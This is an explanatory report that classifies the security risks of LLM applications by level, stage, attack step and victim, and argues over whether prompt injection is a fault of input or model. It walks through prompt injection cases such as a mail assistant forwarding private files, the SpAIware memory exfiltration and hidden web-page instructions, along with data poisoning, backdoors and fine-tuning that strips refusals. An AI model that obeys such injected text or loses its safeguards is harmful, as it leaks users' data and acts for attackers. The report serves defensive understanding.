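# Input-level, model-level and output-level risks in applications built on large language models

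## The parts of an LLM application and the three levels of risk

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation of it. Most people use LLMs through applications such as chatbots, coding tools and email assistants, which combine a model with instructions, stored data, tools and checks. *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 risks, divided into 44 narrower topics, and sorts them by the module of the system in which each arises.

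A simpler classification of the same kind has three levels. Input-level risks act on the text the model reads. The standard example is prompt injection, in which an attacker gets a model to treat the attacker's text as instructions. Model-level risks act on the model itself, as when someone plants bad examples in its training data (data poisoning) or uses further training to remove its safeguards (fine-tuning misuse). Output-level risks arise from what people or programs do with the text the model writes, such as passing it off as the words of a real person (impersonation). Telling these levels apart takes some knowledge of how an application works.

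### From a request to an action

Suppose someone asks a mail assistant when their train leaves on Friday. The application includes the question in a much longer text that it builds for the model. This text usually opens with the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt. Descriptions of the available tools come next, then whatever the application has looked up, the earlier conversation and the question itself. All of this together is the context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens included when sampling from the model. A token is a word or piece of a word that the software represents as a whole number.

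The looked-up material comes from retrieval and memory. Retrieval searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the request and copies them into the context. A common method uses a small model to turn each document and the request into a list of numbers, called a vector, and then picks the documents whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the request's. Memory consists of notes about a user that the assistant stores and adds to later contexts. The notes are in a file or database outside the model, which itself retains nothing between conversations.

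*A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) writes the assembly of a model's context as C = A(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ). The parts c₁ to cₙ are instructions, outside knowledge, tool definitions, memory, the current state of the user or the world, and the user's request. The function A formats these parts and joins them into the single sequence that the model receives. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of the security weaknesses of LLM applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. Developers often put markers around untrusted text, but Willison (2025) points out in the series of posts *Prompt injection* that the markers are themselves tokens in the same sequence.

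The model uses the context to compute a probability for every possible next token. The application's software picks one, appends it to the context, and repeats the computation until the reply is complete. A person may then read the reply, or a program may insert it into a web page or turn it into a command and run it with no human watching. In an agent, an application where the model uses tools in a loop, a program carries out the tool call the model wrote, adds the result to the context, and calls the model again.

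### The formula

A short formula covers the process:

y = f_θ(c)

Here c is the context and y is the output, including any tool call. The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for the model's weights, often billions of numbers that are set during training and stay the same between conversations. The letter f stands for the model's architecture, the fixed arithmetic that combines the weights and the context.

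The formula simplifies in two respects. Most applications pick each token partly at random, so the same context can yield different replies, and f_θ(c) is shorthand for a draw from a probability distribution. *A Survey of Context Engineering* gives the full version, which for a reply of n tokens is

P_θ(y | c) = P_θ(y₁ | c) × P_θ(y₂ | y₁, c) × … × P_θ(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, c)

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the context and the tokens already written. The formula also simplifies the case of agents, which apply it many times. After each step, the output y and the result of any tool call are added to the context c.

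For assistants that adapt to one person, *Personalization Meets Safety* (Luo, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant, y = LLM(x, U, M), where x is the request, U is a profile of the user and M is a memory built from past conversations. All three are parts of c. The variant omits the weights, θ, but the paper treats methods that adapt an assistant by changing θ as a separate family with its own risks.

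### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

Training sets the model's weights, θ, through many small adjustments. In the longest stage, pre-training, the developer runs the model over a huge body of web pages, books and other text, adjusting θ each time to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Two shorter stages usually follow. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on a smaller collection of good answers to instructions. Then people rank alternative replies, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developer adjusts θ towards replies that the second model scores highly. Models learn to refuse dangerous requests largely in these two later stages. The term "safety training" covers both stages and other work with the same aim. Every stage uses material from outsiders, whether scraped pages or the judgements of hired raters.

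Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Companies and people other than the model's developer can do it too, since many providers let customers fine-tune through an online service, and anyone with the hardware can fine-tune a model whose weights are public.

In *Panza*, Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that drafts email in its user's style and runs on the user's own machine. They calculated that changing every weight of a 7-billion-weight model would take more than 60 gigabytes of graphics memory, while a strong gaming computer has 24. So they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a fixed model. The model that answers the user has weights θ = θ₀ + Δ, where θ₀ is the original weights and Δ is the adapter.

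The most common design, the low-rank adapter, keeps Δ small by writing the correction to a large table of weights as the product of two smaller tables, one tall and thin, the other short and wide. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, and correcting each of them separately would take as many again. If the tall table has 8 columns and the short one has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent of the original. Nicolicioiu and colleagues combined this method with direct corrections to a small selection of individual weights, and training usually took under an hour. A provider can keep one shared model and load a different adapter for each customer, or merge an adapter into the base weights permanently, as Panza does.

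Their training data came from the user's sent mail. For each old message, a language model wrote a short instruction that might have prompted it, and they then fine-tuned the assistant to produce the message from that instruction. For comparison, they also gave the user's old messages through retrieval to models without fine-tuning. These models could write coherent mail with the right personal details but largely failed to match the person's style. The fine-tuned models matched it well enough that human readers could attribute the drafts to the right author. In this test, which covered only nine mailboxes, the context c was adequate for supplying facts, but matching the style required changing the weights θ.

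### The three levels

An input-level risk acts through the context and leaves the weights unchanged. Some part of the context c is altered to give c′, and the application computes f_θ(c′). A model-level risk acts by changing the weights, through training data or control of training, so the application computes f_θ′(c) even when the context is ordinary. An output-level risk arises from the model's output y and what people or programs then do with it. It can arise even when the context and weights are exactly as the developer intended.

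These definitions classify a risk by what has changed, which settles some cases that the usual terms leave unclear. A backdoor is behaviour planted in the weights that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Although the trigger is in c, a backdoor is a model-level risk because the planted behaviour is in θ. "Poisoning" is a looser term. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, observe that its meaning depends on whether the poisoned object is training data, a document store, a tool description or an assistant's memory. Of these, only poisoned training data changes θ. A false document in a retrieval store reaches the model as part of the context, so it is an input-level risk no matter how long it stays in the store.

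### A mail assistant as the example

An email assistant has all the parts if it reads its owner's incoming mail, keeps notes about the owner, has an adapter trained on the owner's past messages, and can send mail in the owner's name. Panza is a working example of some of this, since it combines an adapter with retrieval and plugs into Gmail through a browser extension. The ability to act on mail comes from Willison's explanation of injection, which uses a hypothetical assistant that searches, summarises and forwards messages on request.

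Different people can write to different parts of such an assistant:

| Part | What it holds in the mail assistant | Who can put text or examples there |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions (in c) | The assistant's duties and limits | The developer |
| Request (in c) | What the owner asks for | The owner |
| Retrieved documents (in c) | Messages that bear on the request | Anyone who can send the owner mail |
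| Memory (in c) | Notes on the owner's contacts and habits | The assistant, drawing on what it has read |
| Tool results (in c) | Search results, calendar entries | Whoever supplies the underlying data |
| Base model (in θ) | General ability and safety training | The model's maker, and indirectly the authors of its training text |
| Adapter (in θ) | The owner's style | Whoever chooses or supplies the training messages |

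Each of the four risks named at the start arises somewhere in it. In the prompt injection case, a stranger sends the owner a message with instructions for the assistant to forward private documents. The application copies the message into c, and the model may act on it as if the owner had asked.

In data poisoning, an attacker would slip doctored messages into the data the developer uses to train the adapter, teaching the assistant a behavior the attacker chose. In fine-tuning misuse, someone with permission to train the adapter chooses examples that weaken the base model's refusals.

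An attacker needs only the assistant's output to impersonate its owner. Someone with access to the assistant can have it write to the owner's bank or colleagues as the owner. An attacker can also train a copy of the assistant on a leaked mailbox, and Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that 50 to 100 messages are enough.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Like injection, it works through c, and many writers treat the two as the same. *Mapping LLM Security Landscapes* (2024) follows an earlier edition of the risk list from OWASP, a software security foundation, in giving "jail-breaking" as the everyday name for direct prompt injection, meaning injection by the user.

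Willison, who coined "prompt injection" in 2022, objects to this. The name came from SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a command and the database runs that text as part of the command. In Willison's account, an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted text to untrusted text. A jailbreak doesn't require this, because someone can try to get past a model's refusal even when there is no system prompt and there are no documents.

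The mail assistant shows that injection and jailbreaking can each happen without the other. A stranger's message asking for the latest sales figures is an injection but not a jailbreak, because forwarding a file is a routine task that no safety training forbids. The request is wrong only because of who made it. Willison warns that a filter trained to recognise jailbreaks may well let this message through, since it checks for forbidden subjects and familiar tricks, and the message's wording is harmless.

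Injection and jailbreaking can still overlap. Many applications put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, where a user's text can override them, and a message that does this is both an injection and a jailbreak. NIST classifies everything that a system's own user types in order to attack it as a direct prompting attack. Such an attack is a jailbreak if it aims to get around restrictions on output, and a direct prompt injection if it adds instructions on top of more trusted ones, so a single attack can be both. Natanzi and Tang likewise say that jailbreaking can be a subclass or a goal of injection, which attackers also use to steal data and misuse tools.

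It is better to distinguish injection from jailbreaking by whose instructions the model followed and which rule it broke than by how elaborate the attack is. Cui and colleagues use elaborateness, describing injection as inserting a malicious phrase and jailbreaking as building an elaborate scenario. Theirs is the least useful of these tests, because an injected message can also be elaborate and some jailbreaks are very short.

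In a March 2024 post, Willison also ranks jailbreaks and prompt injections by severity. He writes that a jailbreak usually results in an embarrassing screenshot, while the harm from an injection depends on what the application can access and do. His claim about injections has held up well, but his claim about jailbreaks was a judgement about the models of early 2024, and it gets weaker as models become more capable of helping with dangerous technical work.

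### Attacks and accidents

The definitions of the three levels do not require an attacker, although all the examples so far have involved one. Natanzi and Tang define an attack as an intentional action by an adversary, and a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit or that can be "accidentally triggered". The same weakness in the mail assistant can therefore lead to an attack or an accident. At the input level, a colleague may write "please send this to the whole team", meaning the owner, and the assistant may take the request as addressed to itself. The mechanism is the same as in an injection, but the colleague has done nothing wrong. At the model level, Luo and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on a user's benign data may erode the base model's safety training. At the output level, the assistant may get a date wrong and send it to a client under the owner's name.

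Some defences work equally well against accidents and attacks. If the assistant has to ask before it sends anything, the owner can stop it from acting on either the colleague's misread sentence or the stranger's planted one. A developer can estimate how often accidents happen by watching ordinary use, and a safeguard that catches 99 per cent of them removes most of the problem. That estimate does not apply to attacks, because attackers choose their inputs deliberately. In Willison's view, a 99 per cent safeguard fails as security because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining one per cent and then use it every time.

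## Four ways of grouping the risks, and the case for each

Researchers sort the risks of LLM applications by level (input, model or output), by the stage at which an attacker gets in, by the steps of an attack, or by who is harmed. Most published taxonomies mix these principles, so "prompt injection" or "poisoning" can appear in different categories depending on which principle a taxonomy applies first.

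### Sorting by level

Sorting by level is practical because someone who knows which part of an application a risk acts on has a good idea of where to put a check and who has to act. Cui and colleagues argue this way for their module-based taxonomy. They observe that most earlier taxonomies started from the content of a model's output. The cause of bad output could be anywhere in the system.

Their example is a leak of private data. The cause may be a manipulative prompt, personal details in the training data, or a bug in the surrounding software. ChatGPT once exposed users' chat histories because of flaws in an open-source library for connecting to a database. A developer who traces a leak to the input module can harden the application against manipulative prompts. A leak that comes from the language model requires a training method that protects privacy, and one that comes from the software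 requires a bug fix.

The taxonomy has four modules, one more than the three levels:

| Module | Risks in it | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompts on unsafe topics; adversarial prompts (injection and jailbreaking) | Input |
| Language model | Privacy leakage; toxicity and bias; hallucination (fluent but false statements); attacks on the model, including poisoning | Model |
| Toolchain | Flaws in development software, in hardware and in external tools | No single level |
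| Output | Harmful content; untruthful content; unhelpful uses such as plagiarism and writing malware | Output |

The match in the last column is loose. Cui and colleagues put hallucination under the language model because its causes include gaps and errors in the training data. If risks are grouped by what has changed, hallucination is an output-level risk, since it needs no change to the context or the weights. They in effect list it twice, because "untruthful content" in the output module is largely the same problem when it reaches the user. Listing both is somewhat useful because a developer can work on the cause in training and also catch false statements in the output.

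The toolchain module separates risks that the three levels group together. Malicious instructions on a web page that the application retrieves belong to the input module, while malicious instructions from the provider of an external tool belong to the toolchain module. Both are input-level risks because the attacker's text ends up in the context c. Cui and colleagues sort by the component that supplied the text, which helps a developer decide whether to drop a supplier.

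IBM uses two related divisions. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes a catalogue that groups risks by origin: input, inference (running a trained model), output, and non-technical sources. Each group has subdivisions such as accuracy, fairness and explainability. The entry for hallucination, for instance, is in the output group under robustness. It explains why the problem matters and names related risks in other lists, such as "confabulation" in a NIST framework. Companies use the catalogue to decide which risks apply to a planned product and record why they excluded the others.

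The other division has only two parts. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) built models that flag risky text going into or out of another LLM. They name prompts and responses as the two main sources of risk, and argue that detecting each is a fundamentally different task, because prompts come from outside and responses come from the model. For part of the training data, three people independently labelled both the prompt and the response in each of 7,000 pairs. The models check both prompts and responses for violence, profanity, social bias and several other harms. They check only prompts for jailbreaking, and only responses for claims that the retrieved documents do not support.

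This division has no model level, which makes sense for a tool that reads text and cannot see another model's weights. A check can be hard even when it is clear where to put it. The human labellers agreed less about which prompts were jailbreaks than about any other category of prompt, with an agreement score of 0.725 against 0.817 to 0.894 for the rest.

The three-level scheme has no clear originator and exists in several versions. Li and Fung, in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, divide threats into prompt attacks on a running model, attacks during training, misuse by malicious people, and the inherent risks of autonomous agents. Apart from the agent category, this is close to input, model and output. ByteByteGo's newsletter article *LLM Security Basics* has five parts: input, retrieval, model, tools and output. It puts direct prompt injection under input but indirect injection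 under retrieval, and it puts leaks of the system prompt under the model, although the system prompt is part of the context. Anyone who uses a level-based scheme therefore has to define its boundaries.

### What distinguishes the levels

Five features separate the levels when the test is which of c, θ and y the risk acts on or arises from:

| Feature | Input level | Model level | Output level |
|---|---|---|---|
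| Point of entry | Any text in the context: a request, a web page, a memory note, a tool result | Training data, a fine-tuning job, or a model or adapter from a supplier | None needed; anyone who can obtain the model's text can misuse it |
| What changes | The context c | The weights θ | Nothing in the application; the change is in what a reader believes or a program does |
| How long it lasts | One request, or as long as the application keeps copying the stored text into contexts | Until someone retrains or replaces the model, or removes the adapter | As long as the text circulates or its effects last |
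| Who is affected | Users whose contexts contain the text, and anyone their assistant acts on | Everyone who relies on those weights, from one adapter's owner to all the customers of a base model | Recipients of the text and the people it imitates, who may never have used the application |
| Who can repair it | The application's developer, or a user who can delete the stored text | Whoever controls the weights | The developer, before delivery; after that, recipients, platforms and the makers of receiving programs |

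The last row matters most after an incident. Natanzi and Tang point out that some incidents call for deleting or quarantining an assistant's memories, while others call for retraining a model or withdrawing it. Suppose the mail assistant starts forwarding invoices to a stranger. If the cause is a planted note in its memory, the owner can stop the forwarding by deleting the note. If the assistant learned the behaviour from doctored examples in its adapter's training data, searching the mailbox and memory will find nothing, and someone has to remove the adapter.

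Changes to the weights can also survive attempts to repair them. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), cites experiments in which backdoors in a pre-trained model survived later fine-tuning by its users, and others in which they survived further safety training. How long an attack lasts is still a poor test of its level, because a poisoned adapter is gone as soon as the provider replaces it, while a planted note can stay in memory for years.

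### Sorting by stage and by the attacker's access

Sorting attacks by the stage at which they happen and the access they require helps a defender see how the attacker got the opportunity, which an attack's level does not show.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attacker access. An attacker with query access can send prompts to the model, which is enough for direct prompt injection, for extracting a hidden system prompt, and for some attempts to copy the model from its answers. An attacker with resource control can alter the documents or web pages that an application will read, which indirect prompt injection requires. An attacker with training data control can poison the data by inserting or changing training examples. An attacker with model control can change the weights themselves, through a fine-tuning service or because the weights are public. The attacker can then distribute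 a model with a backdoor, or remove a model's refusals, which Vassilev and colleagues call fine-tuning circumvention.

These distinctions can separate risks at the same level. Direct and indirect injection are both input-level risks, but the attacker is the user in a direct injection and a third party in an indirect one. Data poisoning and fine-tuning misuse both change the model's weights, but a poisoner may control only a few of the billions of pages a developer collects, whereas someone running a fine-tuning job can choose every example.

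The argument for sorting by access is that developers decide who gets it. Publishing a model's weights gives model control to everyone. Offering the model only as an online service limits most people to query access, unless the service includes fine-tuning. Connecting an assistant to a mailbox gives resource control to anyone who knows the address. A developer can review these decisions before launch and list the attacks that each one makes possible, without predicting the exact wording of any attack.

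Sorting by stage also reflects how companies build these products. Vassilev and colleagues broadly distinguish attacks on training from attacks on a model in use. They note that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications on it. The stage of an attack therefore points to the organisation whose controls failed.

Their taxonomy combines several of these groupings, though. For generative AI, it first sorts attacks by the attacker's goal: to make a system unavailable, to make it perform wrongly, to obtain private information, or to get around restrictions on its use. It then considers access, followed by the stage and the attacker's knowledge of the system. Indirect prompt injection appears under availability, integrity and privacy because the same technique can serve all three goals.

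Natanzi and Tang make the stages themselves the main categories and distinguish eight:

1. data collection
2. pre-training
3. post-training alignment, which includes safety training
4. packaging and supply of the finished model
5. retrieval and memory
6. prompting and inference
7. the use of tools by agents
8. deployment and maintenance

They combine the stages with seven kinds of attacker. The weakest can only send prompts, and a more capable one sends many prompts and learns from the replies. One writes content that an application will retrieve, one influences training data, one supplies adapters or fine-tuning data, and one tampers with model files and software packages. The last is an insider with access to logs, stored data and model versions.

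Their best argument for this much detail is that "poisoning" is ambiguous. The right defence depends on what the attacker has poisoned, and a defence that protects one target may do nothing for the others. For example, an attacker might plant a false message giving a supplier's new bank details. If it is in a training set, the developer can trace where the data came from, remove duplicates and scan for planted examples. If it is in the store of documents that the assistant searches, the developer can restrict the sources and label each passage with its origin. If it is in the assistant's memory, the developer needs to keep different users' memories apart and check whether old notes are still correct.

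They make the same point about "prompt injection". The attacker's text may come directly from a user, or from a retrieved document, a stored memory or a tool's output. Like Willison, they say the harm depends on what the application can do.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), which uses "poisoning" in the narrower sense of tampering with training, reaches a related conclusion. It finds that much of the current vocabulary comes from earlier work on classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed categories, and fits text generators badly. A poisoned spam filter lets the wrong message through, which is easy to define and count, whereas a poisoned LLM might slant its answers about one company or write insecure code when its input contains a certain phrase. The review proposes describing each attack by four specifications and measuring it by six metrics.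 It also groups published attacks into four themes: poisons that target concepts, are hard to detect, persist, or are aimed at unusual tasks.

Sorting by stage covers some attacks that the three levels miss. Natanzi and Tang include tampering with a tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. This can change how a model handles a dangerous word without any change to the user's text or the model's weights. They also include poisoned monitoring logs, which could hide an attack.

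The drawback is complexity, since eight stages and seven kinds of attacker allow 56 combinations, and a real attack often belongs to several at once. Natanzi and Tang accept this and deliberately let the names of attacks overlap. Their example is an injection that arrives in a poisoned document, hides behind unusual characters, reveals the system prompt and then triggers a tool with too many permissions. That level of detail suits a research survey, but it may be more than a small team can use when deciding what to fix this week.

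### Sorting by the steps of an attack

An attack like that one unfolds in a series of steps. Security analysts have long described computer intrusions this way, calling the series a "kill chain" and looking for places to interrupt it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to LLM applications. It uses "promptware" to mean malware in the form of a prompt that gets an application's model to carry out malicious actions. The prompt can be text, an image or a sound recording.

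They argue that "prompt injection" has become a catch-all term that hides how much the attacks have changed. In 2022 an injection typically got a chatbot to give a silly or forbidden reply. Later attacks stayed in an application across conversations, spread to other applications and users, and in some demonstrations operated devices in people's homes. They add that the old comparison with SQL injection understates the danger, because an SQL injection usually affects one database, while an injected prompt can use any permission the application has.

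Their chain has seven steps:

1. Initial access: the attacker gets text into the context, for instance through an email or a calendar invitation that the assistant will read.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model past a rule that would otherwise stop it. Brodt and colleagues call this jailbreaking, and they include rules in the system prompt as well as those from safety training.
3. Reconnaissance: the text gets the model to find out which files, tools and storage the application can reach.
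4. Persistence: the instructions enter some form of storage and come back in later contexts.
5. Command and control: the assistant keeps fetching new instructions from a place on the internet that the attacker controls.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other applications, devices or people.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets what they wanted, such as stolen data, a payment or the ability to run code.

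An attack need not include every step. An attacker can skip privilege escalation if the injected instructions are for a routine task, and reconnaissance if they already know the application. In a conventional intrusion, reconnaissance comes before the break-in, but here the attacker does it afterwards, using the injected text from inside the application. Command and control is the most demanding step because it requires both persistence and an application that fetches outside content.

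Brodt and colleagues also separate two kinds of persistence that a level-based scheme treats alike. A malicious email in a mailbox has no effect until a request leads the assistant to retrieve it. A malicious note in an assistant's long-term memory goes into every later conversation, whatever the user asks about. Both are input-level because both act through c, but the note is much more reliable for the attacker.

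With this scheme, defenders can see that they have more than one chance to stop an attack. If a filter misses a malicious email, the attacker gains initial access, but the attack may still fail later. If the assistant needs its owner's approval to save anything to memory, the owner can prevent persistence. Software that compares outgoing mail with incoming mail can catch a message copying itself between mailboxes. Defenders who think of the whole attack as "an injection" are likely to put all their effort into the filter.

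Brodt and colleagues tested the chain against 36 incidents and studies, most of which involved at least three of its steps. They call it "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy", and say that attackers may skip or merge steps. A more serious limit is that the chain has no separate step for data poisoning or fine-tuning misuse, because these happen during training and promptware by definition acts on a model in use. The chain therefore describes input-level attacks and their consequences in detail, but cannot replace a scheme that covers all the risks.

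### Sorting by victim and by harm

A person whose data has leaked, or a regulator, is more likely to start from who was harmed and how than from the steps of the attack, which matter to the people trying to stop it. *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* (Derner, Batistič and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks first by their target, which can be the user, the model or a third party. It then sorts them by which of three properties traditionally protected by information security they threaten: confidentiality (only authorised people see the information), integrity (the information stays accurate and complete) and availability (authorised people can use the service when they need it).

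Attacks on the user interfere with the exchange between a person and a model. An eavesdropper who reads the conversation breaches confidentiality, and an attacker who alters the user's question or the model's answer in transit breaches integrity. Blocking either message breaches availability, as does padding the request so that clutter buries the useful part of the answer. Some attackers carry out these attacks by running a fake version of a well-known chatbot.

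Attacks on the model include prompt injection, which Derner and colleagues treat as a breach of the model's integrity. Sending prompts that take a lot of computing power makes the model less available to other users. Copying the model or working out what was in its training data breaches confidentiality.

In attacks on third parties, an attacker uses the LLM to harm someone who may never have used it. The standard example is phishing, in which the attacker poses as a trusted sender to obtain information or get the recipient to open a harmful file. Derner and colleagues had ChatGPT write an email telling employees about a pay rise, which an attacker could send with a malicious spreadsheet attached. The attack would harm the employee who opens the file without changing the model's weights or anyone else's conversation.

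Derner and colleagues argue that their scheme lets users, companies that run models, and outsiders each look up the threats they face. They also argue that security departments can add attacks on LLMs to their existing procedures, because they already work with confidentiality, integrity and availability. The scheme also draws attention to outsiders who receive an application's output. A developer who thinks only about protecting the application could easily overlook them.

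The taxonomy covers only attacks made through prompts and responses, on a model that the attacker cannot inspect. It leaves out backdoors planted in training and direct changes to the model, but includes one form of data poisoning. An attacker can hold many conversations full of false information or misleading feedback, in the hope that the developer will later train on them. If the developer does, then in NIST's terms the attacker has gone from query access to some control of the training data.

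Sorting by target is difficult when the target and the victim are different. In an indirect injection against the mail assistant, the attacker manipulates the model, but the owner loses the documents. The line between tampering with a user's prompt and injecting a prompt is also hard to draw. To illustrate tampering, Derner and colleagues put a hidden instruction to answer wrongly in front of a question about the capital of Spain, and ChatGPT replied "Lisbon". They count this as an attack on the user and injection as an attack on the model, although indirect injection also works by adding an attacker's instruction to someone else's request.

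The three traditional properties also leave out harms that matter in an LLM application. An answer that stereotypes a group of people may breach none of them. Natanzi and Tang add safety, privacy, fairness, accountability and what they call agency control, meaning that a model stays within its user's wishes and its own permissions. Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, where an attacker gets around the owner's restrictions to obtain harmful output.

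Even the taxonomy by Cui and colleagues, which is built on modules, uses harms for many of its headings. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of published risk frameworks, lists 12 risks under this taxonomy, its second entry. Of these, privacy leakage, toxicity and bias, harmful content and untruthful content are named after the harm rather than the part of the system that causes it. This is probably unavoidable, because people usually notice the harm first and may have to investigate for some time before they know which part of the application caused it.

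### One attack under all four schemes

The SpAIware attack of September 2024, which Brodt and colleagues include among their incidents, illustrates the differences. A user had ChatGPT read a web page containing an attacker's instructions, which caused ChatGPT to save a malicious note in its long-term memory. The note then entered every later conversation and caused ChatGPT to send data to the attacker.

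| Scheme | Where the attack belongs | What a defender learns |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Input: the web page and then the note alter c, and θ stays the same | Deleting the note ends the attack, and nobody has to retrain the model |
| Stage and access | Retrieval and memory, in a deployed application; the attacker needs resource control | Anyone who can publish a web page that the assistant will read can try it |
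| Step | Initial access, privilege escalation, persistence and actions on objective | Blocking the write to memory would confine the attack to one conversation |
| Victim and harm | By method, an attack on the model's integrity; by effect, a breach of the user's confidentiality | The user has lost private data and needs a warning |

The level is the easiest of these to establish and the most useful for repair, but it does not distinguish SpAIware from an injection that disappears when the conversation ends. SpAIware was serious because it persisted. Natanzi and Tang can record this persistence, since they list stored memory as a route for injected text. They would probably need a second entry under tool use, because the assistant also acted on the instructions.

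The chain describes this attack best. It accounts for the entry, the storage and the theft in order, and it shows that the attack did not explore the application, fetch new instructions or spread to other users. Brodt and colleagues record the privilege escalation as an override of the model's instructions, which is jailbreaking in their broad sense. In the narrower sense, however, the attack may have involved no jailbreak, because safety training does not normally forbid saving a note.

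The attack is hardest to classify under the victim-based scheme. Derner and colleagues would list the method under prompt injection, and therefore under attacks on the model. The effect most closely matches eavesdropping on the user, which they describe as listening in on messages between the user and the model. But here the attacker did not need to intercept anything, because the assistant sent the data.

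A different example would change the ranking. If the attacker had instead doctored the training data of an adapter, the chain would not help, while the level and the stage would show directly who could fix the problem. For a phishing email that a criminal wrote with an ordinary chatbot, the victim is the most informative detail. It is reasonable to sort risks by level first and add the other schemes where they supply information the level lacks, such as the attacker's access or the steps still to come.

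### Where the schemes part

The schemes give different answers on six points:

- Prompt injection: Cui and colleagues place it in the input module, Derner and colleagues among attacks on the model.
- Data poisoning: it is one category by level, but several by stage, each with its own defences.
- Fine-tuning misuse: Vassilev and colleagues class it as an attack, while the promptware chain has no step for it.
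- Stored user data: memory is part of the input by level, a stage for Natanzi and Tang, and a means of persistence in the chain.
- Impersonation: it harms a third party for Derner and colleagues, but is only a possible last step for Brodt and colleagues.
- Defences: sorting by level suggests a check at the part concerned, and sorting by step suggests one at every step.

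## Whether prompt injection is a fault of the input or of the model

Prompt injection is an input-level risk because the attacker changes the context c and leaves the weights θ alone. But security specialists disagree about whether the input or the model is at fault when an attack works. If the fault lies in hostile text, an application's developer can screen the text. If the fault is that models follow instructions in text they were only supposed to read, screening will always miss some attacks, and the people who design and train the models are best placed to help. Much of the disagreement is about the comparison with SQL injection.

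### How an attacker's text comes to act as an instruction

Developers train chat models to give some parts of the context, such as the system prompt, priority over others. But the model receives all the parts, and the markers that separate them, as one sequence of tokens. The same weights process every token, and each calculation can draw on all the tokens before it. No step checks whether a passage has the authority to give instructions, so the model follows its system prompt only because training has made that likely.

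Attackers can imitate the markers that separate one speaker's text from another's. One attack that does this, ChatInject, is among those *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used to test agents. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which models internally represented injected text as coming from the role it imitated.

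Suppose a shop runs a chatbot whose system prompt lists the discounts it may offer and tells it to keep the list secret. In a direct injection, a visitor types a message telling the chatbot to ignore the secrecy rule and print the list. The application places this message after the system prompt and sends both to the model, which computes a likely reply to the combined text, including its two conflicting instructions. If training has not made the model reliably follow the developer's instruction over the visitor's, the reply may contain the list.

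Early research on injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect injection. One of their targets was Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 and had a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser that could read the page a user had open. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker writes instructions on a web page, in text that visitors cannot see.
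2. A user opens the page and asks the assistant about it.
3. The application copies the page's text into the context, including the hidden part.
4. The model computes its reply from the whole context and follows the hidden instructions.
5. The reply misleads the user or, if the application has tools, the model writes a tool call that serves the attacker.

The user has done nothing wrong, and the attacker never accesses the application directly. Greshake and colleagues list several other routes for injection, including emails, public code that a programming assistant reads, and text that a user copies from a website and pastes into a chat. A short injection can also direct the model to fetch a longer one. Greshake and colleagues compare having a model process untrusted documents to running arbitrary code on a computer.

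### Parameterised queries, and why models have none

In SQL, the language programs use to query databases, quotation marks show where a piece of text, such as a visitor's name, begins and ends. In an SQL injection, a visitor can type a quotation mark as part of the name, which ends the name early and makes the database read the rest as part of the command.

Developers can try to remove dangerous characters from the text visitors enter, but the dependable remedy is the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name. The database determines which operations to perform from the command alone, and uses the name only as a value to compare with stored names. If a visitor types a complete SQL command into the name box, the database searches for a customer with that name and finds none.

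The guarantee is easy to state. If q is the command with its placeholder and v is the visitor's text, then

operations(q, v) = operations(q) for every possible v

An agent's design does not guarantee that untrusted text will leave its actions unchanged. The agent draws its next action y from P_θ(y | c), where c is the model's context. The untrusted text is part of c, so any word of it can change the probability of any action.

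In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reports that many people with experience in web security consider prompt injection and SQL injection conceptually similar. On that view, hostile input is the fault and developers can learn to filter it. The view is attractive in practice because a developer can add a filter without access to the model's weights, and many injections contain recognisable phrases or formatting.

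In a December 2025 NCSC post, David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete fix. A database handles instructions and data differently, so a parameterised query can enforce that distinction. An LLM makes no such distinction because there is "only ever 'next token'". David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. Detecting attacks, marking external text and training models to favour the developer's instructions all impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it. These measures can make attacks harder, but David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

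In the NCSC post, David C instead compares an LLM to a "confused deputy", a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Developers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he describes an LLM as "inherently confusable", so its developer can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and limit the harm.

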